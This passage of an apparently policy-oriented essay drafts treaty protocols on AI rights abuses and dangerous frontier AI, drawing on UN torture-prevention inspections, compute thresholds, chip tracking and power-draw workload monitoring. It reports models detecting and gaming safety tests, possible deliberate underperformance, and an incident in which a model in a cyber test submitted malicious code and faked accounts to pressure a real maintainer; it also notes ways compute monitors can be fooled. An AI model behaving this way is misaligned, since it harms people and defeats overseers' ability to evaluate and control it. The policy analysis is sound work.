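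Drafters can limit the judge's power to a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing an imminent attack or arresting a named suspect in a serious crime. But even a search for one person scans everyone who passes the camera. Suppose police scan 100,000 people at a railway station, ten of whom are suspects. The system finds nine of the suspects and wrongly matches one in every thousand innocent people. That produces about 100 false matches and nine correct ones, so roughly 92% of the people flagged are innocent. The protocol should therefore limit each search to a specific place and period, require police to delete the data of everyone who doesn't match, and forbid arrests based on a match alone.

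A blanket exemption for national security would undo most of this. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, proposed a narrower exemption for the Council's convention. A state could restrict the rules only where this was necessary for security or defence and consistent with human rights law. Governments kept the broader exemption. The narrower wording is still better for this protocol, though intelligence agencies will not show their watchlists to foreign experts. As a compromise, a national judge with security clearance could review each case and report the number of authorisations and their legal grounds to the supervisory body, although this would provide much weaker evidence than an inspection.

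Export rules would do more good here than for social scoring, because many governments buy their surveillance systems from abroad. A party could require a licence for each sale and refuse one if the buyer has no law requiring a judge to authorise the system's use. This would protect some people in countries that never join. Producers will object, sometimes correctly, that rivals in non-party states will take the sales.

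### Manipulative AI

Manipulation is the hardest of the three to define, and UNESCO's sentence on forbidden uses does not mention it. The closest endorsement in the recommendation's principles is a hope that education will protect people from "undue influence". A narrow ban might read:

> No party shall allow anyone to deploy an AI system that deceives people, or exploits their age, illness or distress, with the object or effect of changing their behaviour in a way likely to cause them serious harm.

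Advertising, election campaigns and public health messages all try to change behaviour, so the ban needs to require both a forbidden method and a serious harm. Without the words "or effect", the ban would require intent and would miss a company that trains a companion chatbot to keep lonely users talking without intending any harm. An effect is harder to prove, however, and the best evidence is often the company's own experiments on its users.

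Most of the likely offenders are companies, so parties would mainly carry out this duty by legislating. The ban should also bind government agencies that run influence campaigns, at home or abroad. Few governments admit to running such campaigns, and some would probably refuse to ratify a protocol that covers them. Police would need an exception for undercover work, such as using a chatbot that poses as a child to catch abusers, again with a judge's permission.

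An online service can reach people in another country without any export sale. The state where the provider is based should therefore be responsible for users abroad as well as at home.

Governments have endorsed so little here that negotiators could reasonably adopt the first two bans and leave this one for later. Superhuman persuasion would go in the frontier-risk protocol either way.

### Reports, complaints and inquiries

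UN human rights treaties use four means of supervision, and the torture convention of 1984 and its optional protocol between them have all four.

**Periodic reports** are the most common form of supervision. Every few years, each party describes its laws and practice to a committee of independent experts, which questions its delegation, reads reports from campaign groups and publishes recommendations. The committee reviews every party, even those nobody has complained about, but the government under review writes the main document. An AI protocol could make these reports more useful by requiring a register of every public scoring or biometric system, with its supplier, purpose, data sources and the number of people it covers.

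The procedure also needs money. The Committee against Torture, which supervises the convention, closed its session in November 2025 unable to confirm the dates of the next one or which states it would review, according to the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT). That next session took place the following spring.

**Individual complaints** let a person ask the committee to decide whether a state has violated the treaty. Under the torture convention, a person can complain only about states that have separately accepted the procedure, and must normally try the national courts first. The committee examines written arguments from both sides. Its decisions carry legal authority, but no court enforces them. UN Geneva (2026) lists a five-member working group that handles complaints and a rapporteur who deals with reprisals against people who cooperate with the committee.

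Complaints work fairly well against social scoring, since a person who loses a benefit usually notices, but they work badly against surveillance because most people never learn that a camera has identified them. The AI protocol should therefore let organisations complain on behalf of groups without naming a victim.

Under Article 20 of the torture convention, the committee can itself open a confidential inquiry when it receives reliable information that torture is systematic. It may visit a state only with that state's agreement, and states can opt out of the procedure when they join the convention. The committee has completed only about ten inquiries in more than three decades. Inquiries could still be valuable for AI, because a leaked contract or a newspaper report would be enough to start one. If negotiators have to make one procedure optional to win ratifications, they should make complaints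 optional and keep inquiries compulsory.

### Visits under the torture convention's optional protocol

The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) is a separate treaty on visits to places where people are detained. It created a Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which now has 25 independent members, to inspect these places, but it didn't add a new definition of torture or a new ban. A rights protocol on AI would need both bans and inspectors, but its drafters could copy most of the treaty's articles on inspection.

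The optional protocol to the torture convention had 96 parties in November 2025, according to *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025), a UN press release on the New Zealand news site Scoop. That is a little over half as many as the convention has. The total has grown slowly, from 87 at the end of 2017. Of the 94 parties at the end of 2024, 25 were African, 21 Eastern European, 20 Western European or similar, 15 Latin American or Caribbean, and 13 from Asia and the Pacific, according to the UN's *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025). The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined. An AI protocol with similar powers would probably also start without them.

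The Subcommittee draws up a programme of visits and tells each state to expect one, but not which places the inspectors will enter. At least two members go, sometimes with outside experts, and the state may reject a particular expert. The inspectors choose which prisons, police stations or hospitals to visit, arrive unannounced, see any records on treatment and conditions, and interview detainees without witnesses. No official may punish anyone for talking to them, even if the information turns out to be false.

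A state can object to a visit to a particular place only on urgent and compelling grounds that temporarily prevent the visit, such as national defence or serious disorder there. A declared state of emergency is not enough by itself. This is a much better model for AI than a general security exemption, because it lets a state delay an inspection but still requires the state to allow one.

The Subcommittee then sends the state a confidential report, and the state has six months to reply. The Subcommittee publishes the report only if the state asks or has already released part of it. If a state refuses to cooperate or to act on the recommendations, the Committee against Torture can publish the report or make a public statement. By the end of 2025, the Subcommittee had sent 95 reports and states had allowed it to publish 58, or 61%, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on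 Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). States whose reports are published can apply to a special fund for help carrying out the recommendations.

Some governments probably admit inspectors because the reports are confidential. Confidentiality is less suitable for AI, since residents can't challenge a city's scoring system if the report on it is secret. An AI protocol could instead require every report to be published after six months with the state's comments, omitting only personal data and details that would help an attacker.

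### Refused visits and unaffordable ones

The Subcommittee suspended a visit to Azerbaijan in 2014 because officials had kept its delegation out of several places of detention (UN News, *Citing ‘official obstruction,’ UN body dealing with torture suspends Azerbaijan visit*, 2014). It suspended a visit to Ukraine in 2016 over suspected secret detention sites (UN News, *Citing obstruction, UN torture prevention panel suspends Ukraine visit*, 2016). Both governments later let the inspectors return.

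Australia is the more useful case for AI. In October 2022 the inspectors could visit some places, including immigration detention centres, but not others in New South Wales and Queensland, according to University of Technology Sydney's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?*. The optional protocol covers all parts of a federal state without exception, so Australia had no legal excuse. The Subcommittee ended the visit in February 2023. It praised the federal authorities' cooperation but said access in the two states remained unresolved (Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023)). City and provincial governments run many scoring and camera systems, and a national government that ratifies an AI protocol may have similar trouble making them cooperate. The protocol should require each national government to pass the law needed to secure that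 cooperation before it ratifies.

Human Rights Law Centre's *Australia’s credibility on human rights at risk as UN terminates visit* notes that the Subcommittee had by then made more than 80 visits and terminated only one other, to Rwanda. The four suspensions are therefore about 5% of the total, which is a low rate, but the governments most likely to refuse have mostly not joined. Some states also obstruct a visit without stopping it. After completing their 2024 visit to Nigeria, the inspectors complained of a lack of cooperation.

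Lack of money has prevented more visits than refusals have. The Subcommittee made eight visits in 2024 and planned eight for 2025, but made only four because of the UN's cash crisis. At eight visits a year, it would reach each of the 96 parties once every 12 years, or once every 24 years at four visits a year. France ratified in 2008 and was due to receive its first visit in May 2026 (Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body To Make First Visit To Places Of Detention* (2026)). By comparison, the Council of Europe's torture committee made 22 visits in 20 countries in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe’s Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*.

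The UN pays for the Subcommittee from its general budget. The protocol's parties should fund an AI inspectorate separately, so that a UN cash crisis doesn't stop its visits. The inspectorate may also struggle to recruit. By mid-July 2026, states had nominated only six people for 13 vacant seats on the Subcommittee, according to GQUAL Campaign's *What’s at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections* (2026). Engineers who can audit AI systems also have better-paid alternatives.

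National inspectors are part of the answer. The optional protocol requires each party to set up an independent national body with similar powers of access, and these bodies keep working when the international one can't travel. For AI, a country could give the job to its data protection authority. But the Subcommittee complains that many parties are making no effort to create theirs. Australia ratified in 2017, and its national mechanism was among the five new ones the Subcommittee counted in 2025.

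### Whether supervision changes what states do

The largest study of torture prevention, by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, covered 16 countries over 30 years. They rejected existing indices of torture because too many of the year-to-year changes were wrong. They built their own score for the frequency, geographical spread and severity of torture, using human rights reports that they checked against other documents and interviews (International Law Observer). They compared this score with 60 measures of prevention in four groups: safeguards in detention, prosecution of torturers, monitoring by visiting bodies, and complaints (OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients*).

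Safeguards in detention had the strongest link with less torture, especially when police actually told the family and let detainees see a lawyer and a doctor in the first hours. Prosecution and monitoring also had positive effects. Complaints bodies had no detectable preventive effect, although Carver and Handley write in International Law Observer that these bodies may still provide a remedy for individuals.

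This is moderately good evidence for including visits in an AI protocol, with several reservations. The complaints bodies were national ones such as ombudsmen, so the result provides little evidence about UN committees. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which commissioned the research and promotes such visits, notes that the study was not designed to evaluate the optional protocol and that only two of the countries had a working national body under it, for part of the period. This caveat goes against the APT's interest. Petersen objects in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* that the study calculated correlations without analysing how the measures affect one another. In addition, a government that admits inspectors may already have decided to reduce torture.

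The result on safeguards may matter most for AI. The nearest equivalents to a prompt call to a lawyer are telling people that a system has rated or identified them and giving them the reasons for any resulting decision before it takes effect. A protocol should require these duties as well as inspections, because they apply every day, while inspections may be a decade apart.

### Access to systems

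An operator can change a scoring rule in minutes, far faster than a prison can move its cells. Inspectors therefore need to test the system as well as read about it, and to have records that the operator cannot secretly alter.

| Ban | Records to inspect | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Contracts, data sources, scoring rules, log of decisions | Rerun past decisions without the unrelated data |
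| Mass biometric surveillance | Camera locations, watchlists, log of searches | Check a random sample of searches against judges' authorisations |
| Manipulative AI | Instructions given to the system, training targets, company experiments on users | Hold test conversations as users who seem vulnerable |

For most of this work, inspectors need to run their own inputs through the exact version of the model that made the disputed decisions, but they don't need a copy of its weights. Operators should therefore keep old versions and logs for perhaps five years. Such testing is much less intrusive than the data-centre inspections that a frontier-risk protocol might require.

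Drafters could take some wording from the torture protocol, which the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture interprets as obliging states to supply every document that inspectors request, before and during a visit. The protocol also covers private places of detention where people are held with the authorities' consent or acquiescence. An AI protocol could similarly cover any system that a company runs for a public authority. The simplest way to enforce this is to bar authorities from buying or renewing a system unless the contract gives inspectors access to it, wherever the servers are.

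### A complaint about a city's scoring system

Suppose Varn, an invented city in a state that has ratified the protocol, uses a "tenancy reliability" score to rank 1,200 applicants for public housing. Lena, a bus driver, falls from 40th to 900th on the list after she attends a demonstration and gets three parking fines.

She asks the housing office for the reasons, and it tells her only that her score fell. **A secret system could have left her without evidence.** If Varn had not disclosed that it used a score, Lena would have seen only a long wait. The public register and the duty to notify people are meant to prevent this, and a whistleblower or an inquiry is the fallback if the city ignores both.

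Lena then sues. After ten months, the court dismisses her case because the city classifies the scoring rules as confidential. The protocol should allow her to go to the committee without appealing first, because a court can't give her a remedy without seeing the rules.

In month 12 she files her complaint, with the two rankings, the city's letter and the judgment. The committee registers it, asks the state to preserve the data and the current version of the system, and gives the government six months to answer. The government replies that Varn does no scoring. It buys a risk assessment from a company abroad, which treats its method as a trade secret. **The evidence could again be insufficient because the supplier is private.** If the contract has an access clause, the inspectors can test the system under a duty of confidentiality. If it doesn't, and the company's home state is not a party,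 nobody can compel the company to cooperate. The committee can still hold the state responsible for buying a system it cannot explain.

In month 20, inspectors rerun the rankings without the data on fines and demonstrations. Lena returns to 46th place, and 210 other applicants move by more than 100 places. The city argues that fines predict unpaid rent, but its records show that 6% of tenants with fines fell behind on rent, compared with 5% of the others. A difference of one percentage point can't justify a fall of 860 places, and the city gives no reason for counting demonstrations.

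**The committee could also end up without test results if the state refused the visit.** It would then decide from Lena's documents and could treat the refusal as a reason to believe her account, much as UN committees already give weight to a complainant's claims when a government doesn't answer them. It could probably find a violation in her case, but without the test it would not know about the other 210 people.

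In month 26 the committee finds a breach. It tells the state to restore Lena's place, compensate her for the delay, stop using the unrelated data to score any applicant, and report back within six months. The committee can't force the state to obey, but if the state does nothing, it can publish that fact and raise it at the next conference of the parties. Varn might correct only Lena's ranking and keep scoring everyone else as before, so the inspectors should return after a year and run the same test on the new applicants.

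## Drafting a protocol on dangerous AI systems and its verification

Inspectors can check a system that scores housing applicants by rerunning it on people it has already ranked. A protocol on dangerous AI systems has to work earlier, ideally before anyone has built one. Its drafters need a warning sign that outsiders can measure and a way to find computers whose owners may want to hide them. Published proposals differ widely on the warning sign, and the most permissive limit on the scale of AI training is a thousand times the strictest.

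### What published texts would prohibit

The shortest list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
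- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

A drafter can't copy these lines directly into a treaty. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, while the one on power seeking concerns what it does. "Unduly" and "substantially" would also need definitions, and the cyberattack line, read literally, may already forbid some models that companies sell. The statement is more useful on the burden of proof. It proposes that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that developers show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A treaty should also put the burden of proof on developers, since they hold nearly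 all the evidence.

In their CIGI proposal, Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort systems by risk instead. Systems in the lowest tier need no international rules. Systems in the second tier need a licence, with outside safety tests and enough security to prevent theft of the weights. Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run systems in the third tier. Nobody may develop systems in the fourth tier until adequate safety and control methods exist.

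The fourth tier is a ban that can end, which may make it easier to accept. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave it to scientists to decide which systems belong in each tier. They describe the methods for doing this as still in their infancy and suggest relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Experts disagree so much about the danger that this rule could put nearly every new frontier model in the fourth tier.

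The revised version of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets numerical limits on training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

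These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train successors on the same scale.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so a limit on compute alone would slowly lose its effect. Although this argument is serious, a first protocol should probably leave research out, because the restriction would extend to publishing and teaching, and checking it would mean interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores such checks, acknowledges that governments or others could misuse them. Lowering the compute limit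 from time to time would be less intrusive, though it would not help against a sudden breakthrough.

### Compute, capability or conduct

A ban can depend on how much compute a developer uses, on what tests show the system can do, or on what the system has done.

Compute has the great advantage that inspectors can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

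A compute limit misses systems that become dangerous with little training, such as a specialised biology model. It also misses anything people do with a finished model, including running thousands of copies at once. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have since become far more capable, which makes that choice harder to defend.

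Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear, but a failure is weaker evidence than a success. A model that produces a working attack clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The tests also come after training, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them.

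Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers found signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's own report and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much recognising tests changes the model's behaviour.

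Chinese models have the same problem. The lab Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), they went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

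In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results. A wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one.

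These studies concern how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence that a model would hide a dangerous skill. They still create a problem for a treaty, because a government that dislikes a test result could plausibly argue that the model misunderstood the test.

The most convincing evidence is how AI systems have behaved. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. One was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been told to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake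 accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. A protocol should adopt this rule, because developers could otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

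A conduct trigger comes late, and the first act anyone observes could be the catastrophe. It also depends on monitoring, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The most workable design is probably to let compute decide who must apply for a licence and admit inspectors, and to let tests and conduct decide who keeps the licence. A possible text is:

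> 1. No party shall allow anyone to start a training run above the lower limit in the annex without a licence from the agency, or above the upper limit at all.
>
> 2. The agency shall refuse or withdraw a licence unless the developer shows that the system will not, without the developer's authorisation, copy itself, attack computer networks or prevent people from shutting it down, and that it will not give substantial help in making weapons of mass destruction.
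>
> 3. If a licensed system does any of these things, in a test or in use, the developer shall suspend it and inform the agency within 72 hours.

The upper limit corresponds to CIGI's fourth tier, and the parties could raise it when safety methods improve. A developer could normally rely on safeguards to satisfy the second paragraph. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to meet the standard without safeguards, since anyone could remove them after publication. The wording leaves governments free to use AI in their own hacking, which no major power is likely to give up.

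### The chips behind a forbidden run

The limits in the annex determine how many places inspectors must watch. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a standard number format, but training uses only part of that speed. If it uses 40%, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days. A 100-day run therefore needs about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 290 to reach 10^24.

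Those figures are already too high for a well-run project in 2026. Training in a less precise number format doubles the H100's top speed, and Scher and colleagues assume that a good operator could reach half of that, about 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days, at 4 × 10^14 per second | H100s, at 10^15 per second | B200s, at about 2.25 × 10^15 per second |
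|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 120 | 50 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 1,200 | 500 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 |

Nvidia sells chips of the B200's generation in cabinets of 72. A single cabinet could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks.

The proposed limits span this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which forbid training above a set limit. The limit is 10^24 in MIRI's proposal, 10^25 in another, and 10^27 in the other two.

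Koopmanschap and Barten also collected estimates of how many data centres exist at each size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. The researchers who made it thought it was probably too low, and companies have built many more data centres since. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

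At a limit of 10^26, a violator using H100s would need a site of about 29 megawatts, so inspectors could concentrate on hundreds of sites, perhaps somewhat more than a thousand. Inspection on this scale would be a large job but has a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. At a limit of 10^24, the violator would need about 0.3 megawatts, and the number of sites would probably rise into the thousands or beyond ten thousand, many times what the IAEA monitors.

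Newer chips make even the easier case harder to detect. With B200s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a site of only around 10 megawatts, which is about the size at which satellite detection stops being reliable. A violator who can wait a year instead of 100 days needs roughly a quarter of the chips.

A lower limit gives more safety only if somebody can enforce it. Scher and colleagues chose a low one because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and a mistake could be irreversible. Those are good reasons to require reports from smaller sites, but the licensing limit should start near 10^26, where verification has a reasonable chance of working. The largest training runs had passed that level by 2025, so the leading developers would need licences from the first day.

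The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement can last. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause frontier development while the supply of compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation lasts almost 19 months. It lasts about 25 months if the two countries also do matched safety research that each can verify, and nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the assumptions, but it seems right that cheaper monitoring prolongs cooperation, which suggests that governments should pay to develop it before they need it.

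### Declarations and inspections

Verification would start with a register. Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where available. The party then updates the list every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors can use the register to see where the lawful chips should be, but it has no information about chips that a government leaves out.

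Public information in 2026 is enough to catch some omissions. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the untraced chips could also be found, leaving roughly a million. That is enough for about 35 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP at the slower H100 speed, if somebody could gather the chips into large clusters unnoticed.

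New chips are much easier to track than old ones because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory they need. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where chips are, who is using them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. They wrote mainly for American export controls but expect the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

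Taiwan cannot join a UN treaty, which is a problem because it makes most AI chips. Scher and colleagues point to a solution from the nuclear field, where the IAEA inspects Taiwan's facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

On-site inspectors can confirm that the chips match the register, that nobody has added more, and that equipment that should be off is off. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspections. No international AI inspectorate exists in 2026, but the methods are old. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

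For undeclared sites, the protocol needs challenge inspections, which a party can request at short notice. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier MIRI text, would let a majority of the 15-member council order one. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

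In the revised MIRI text, the council at first consists only of the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But no state requested a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years, so a strong right to inspect may go unused.

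### Checking what the chips are computing

A declared data centre may be allowed to run existing models for customers but forbidden to train new ones. Inspectors need to distinguish running from training without reading everything on the machines. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warned in 2024 that much of the necessary technology needed significant research before anyone could use it. Several teams have since tested parts of it.

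*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most promising result. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model trained only on permitted work then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, although Kimpson had disguised some of the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

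Earlier methods learned from labelled examples of training and ordinary use. Kimpson reports that two other teams reached 97% and 98% accuracy this way in 2026, but that the detection rate fell below 50% for some disguises that were not in the labelled examples.

Kimpson's check depends on a complete and uncontaminated recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording triggers constant alarms, which reveal the problem, but if an operator has contaminated the recording, the monitor can miss forbidden training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording themselves and test the monitor afterwards.

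The experiment also involved one chip and a very small AI model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate. Large training runs use many chips at once, so inspectors could look for alarms that coincide, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a working data centre.

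Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this without a processor that both sides trust. Someone must still analyse the record to decide whether the work was permitted, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace many visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that such methods are feasible in principle, but that some are more mature than others. Scher and colleagues expect that versions able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would have inspectors switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify. That rule would give operators a strong reason to cooperate, but it would be very expensive for a country whose businesses depend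 on AI.

### Whistleblowers and national intelligence

Employees can report things that sensors can't detect, such as a secret site, a false declaration or an order to hide a test result. Comparatively few people have the skills to run a secret frontier project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. A government hiding a large project would have to rely on many people with valuable skills and other job offers to stay silent.

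The earlier MIRI text would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports. Parties would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and the agency would accept anonymous reports. As of 2026, the Paris Call's signatories have promised protected channels, but a domestic promise is of little use to someone whose own government is breaking the treaty. Asylum matters more in that case, and it requires willing host countries but no new technology. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward in open societies, so their reports would expose those countries more than others.

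National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host's permission. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. One automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Smaller data centres have the same kind of air conditioning as hospitals and supermarkets. Agencies with secret sources may do better than these public results suggest.

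Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if a state is actively concealing it. That range includes the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Verification could make such a project risky and difficult, but it couldn't guarantee that none exists.

Intelligence is hard to use as proof, because agencies don't want to reveal their sources and are sometimes wrong, as the American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed. The protocol should accept it as grounds for a challenge inspection but not for a finding of violation. Parties should also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on missiles.

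### The bodies a protocol needs

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose five bodies and suggest that these could also serve other protocols. Only some of them could serve a rights protocol.

| Body | Main work in the CIGI proposal | Use for the rights protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Sets the risk tiers and decides on enforcement | None; different states have to agree |
| Commission | Assesses the risks of types of AI system and updates its findings | Full, as the parent treaty's scientific panel |
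| Agency | Writes licensing standards, accredits national auditors, monitors parties | Partial; shared training and secure records, but separate inspectors |
| Laboratory | Trains systems too risky for companies, and researches safety | Little, beyond tools for testing systems |
| Adjudicator | Settles disputes and recommends penalties to the council | Disputes between states, but not individuals' complaints |

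The council is the most politically difficult part. MIRI reduced it from 15 members to two, recognising that no agreement can work without the United States and China, but this gives other countries little reason to accept the limits. A council with permanent seats for those two and elected seats for other countries is a reasonable compromise, provided that no member can veto an inspection.

The agency could be fairly small, because it would license and audit developers itself only in countries without an accredited national body. Elsewhere, the existing AI safety institutes could do the work.

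Negotiators can leave the laboratory until later, because rival governments would have to share their most dangerous technology there and protect it from theft together. Without the laboratory, the third tier becomes part of the ban. This would mean giving up some benefits, such as medical research, but negotiators would have one less institution to argue about.

### Sovereignty, trade secrets and military use

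Many governments will object to foreign officials inspecting their data centres. Supporters can reply that states already accept this for nuclear and chemical plants, that every party faces the same inspections, and that the earlier MIRI text lets the host help choose the inspectors. These are good answers on inspections, but they don't address that text's "Protective Actions" clause, which would let a party, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb another country's AI hardware, even if that country had never joined. MIRI reasons that one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. A protocol under a UN framework should leave this clause out, since few governments would sign a text that authorises attacks on them. If a major power then cheated, the main penalty would be that its rivals resumed their own training.

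Some critics worry instead that the protocol would give governments too much power over their own people. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse chip registers and the monitoring of researchers. They reply that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology ever built in the hands of one to ten people. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify every measure. The earlier text called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment, while the revised text mentions only employment. A protocol that leaves out research bans could drop both kinds of monitoring.

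The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Under the revised MIRI text, a developer must disclose all its training code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could read an American company's code and then block its training run, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese company. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data and requires a log of what they view, but they could still remember what they read.

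A better division is to let accredited national auditors read the code, while foreign inspectors count chips and use outside sensors like Kimpson's, which reveal much less. A national auditor may protect a favored domestic company, but foreign inspectors could partly correct for this by comparing the auditor's account of each run with the sensor records.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will want an exemption for their own data centres. If they get one, any government that wants to cheat will put the forbidden project on a military base. Scher and colleagues would keep military sites under the same limits but inspect them differently, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. For 13 years, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles,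 but they could not enter the factories.

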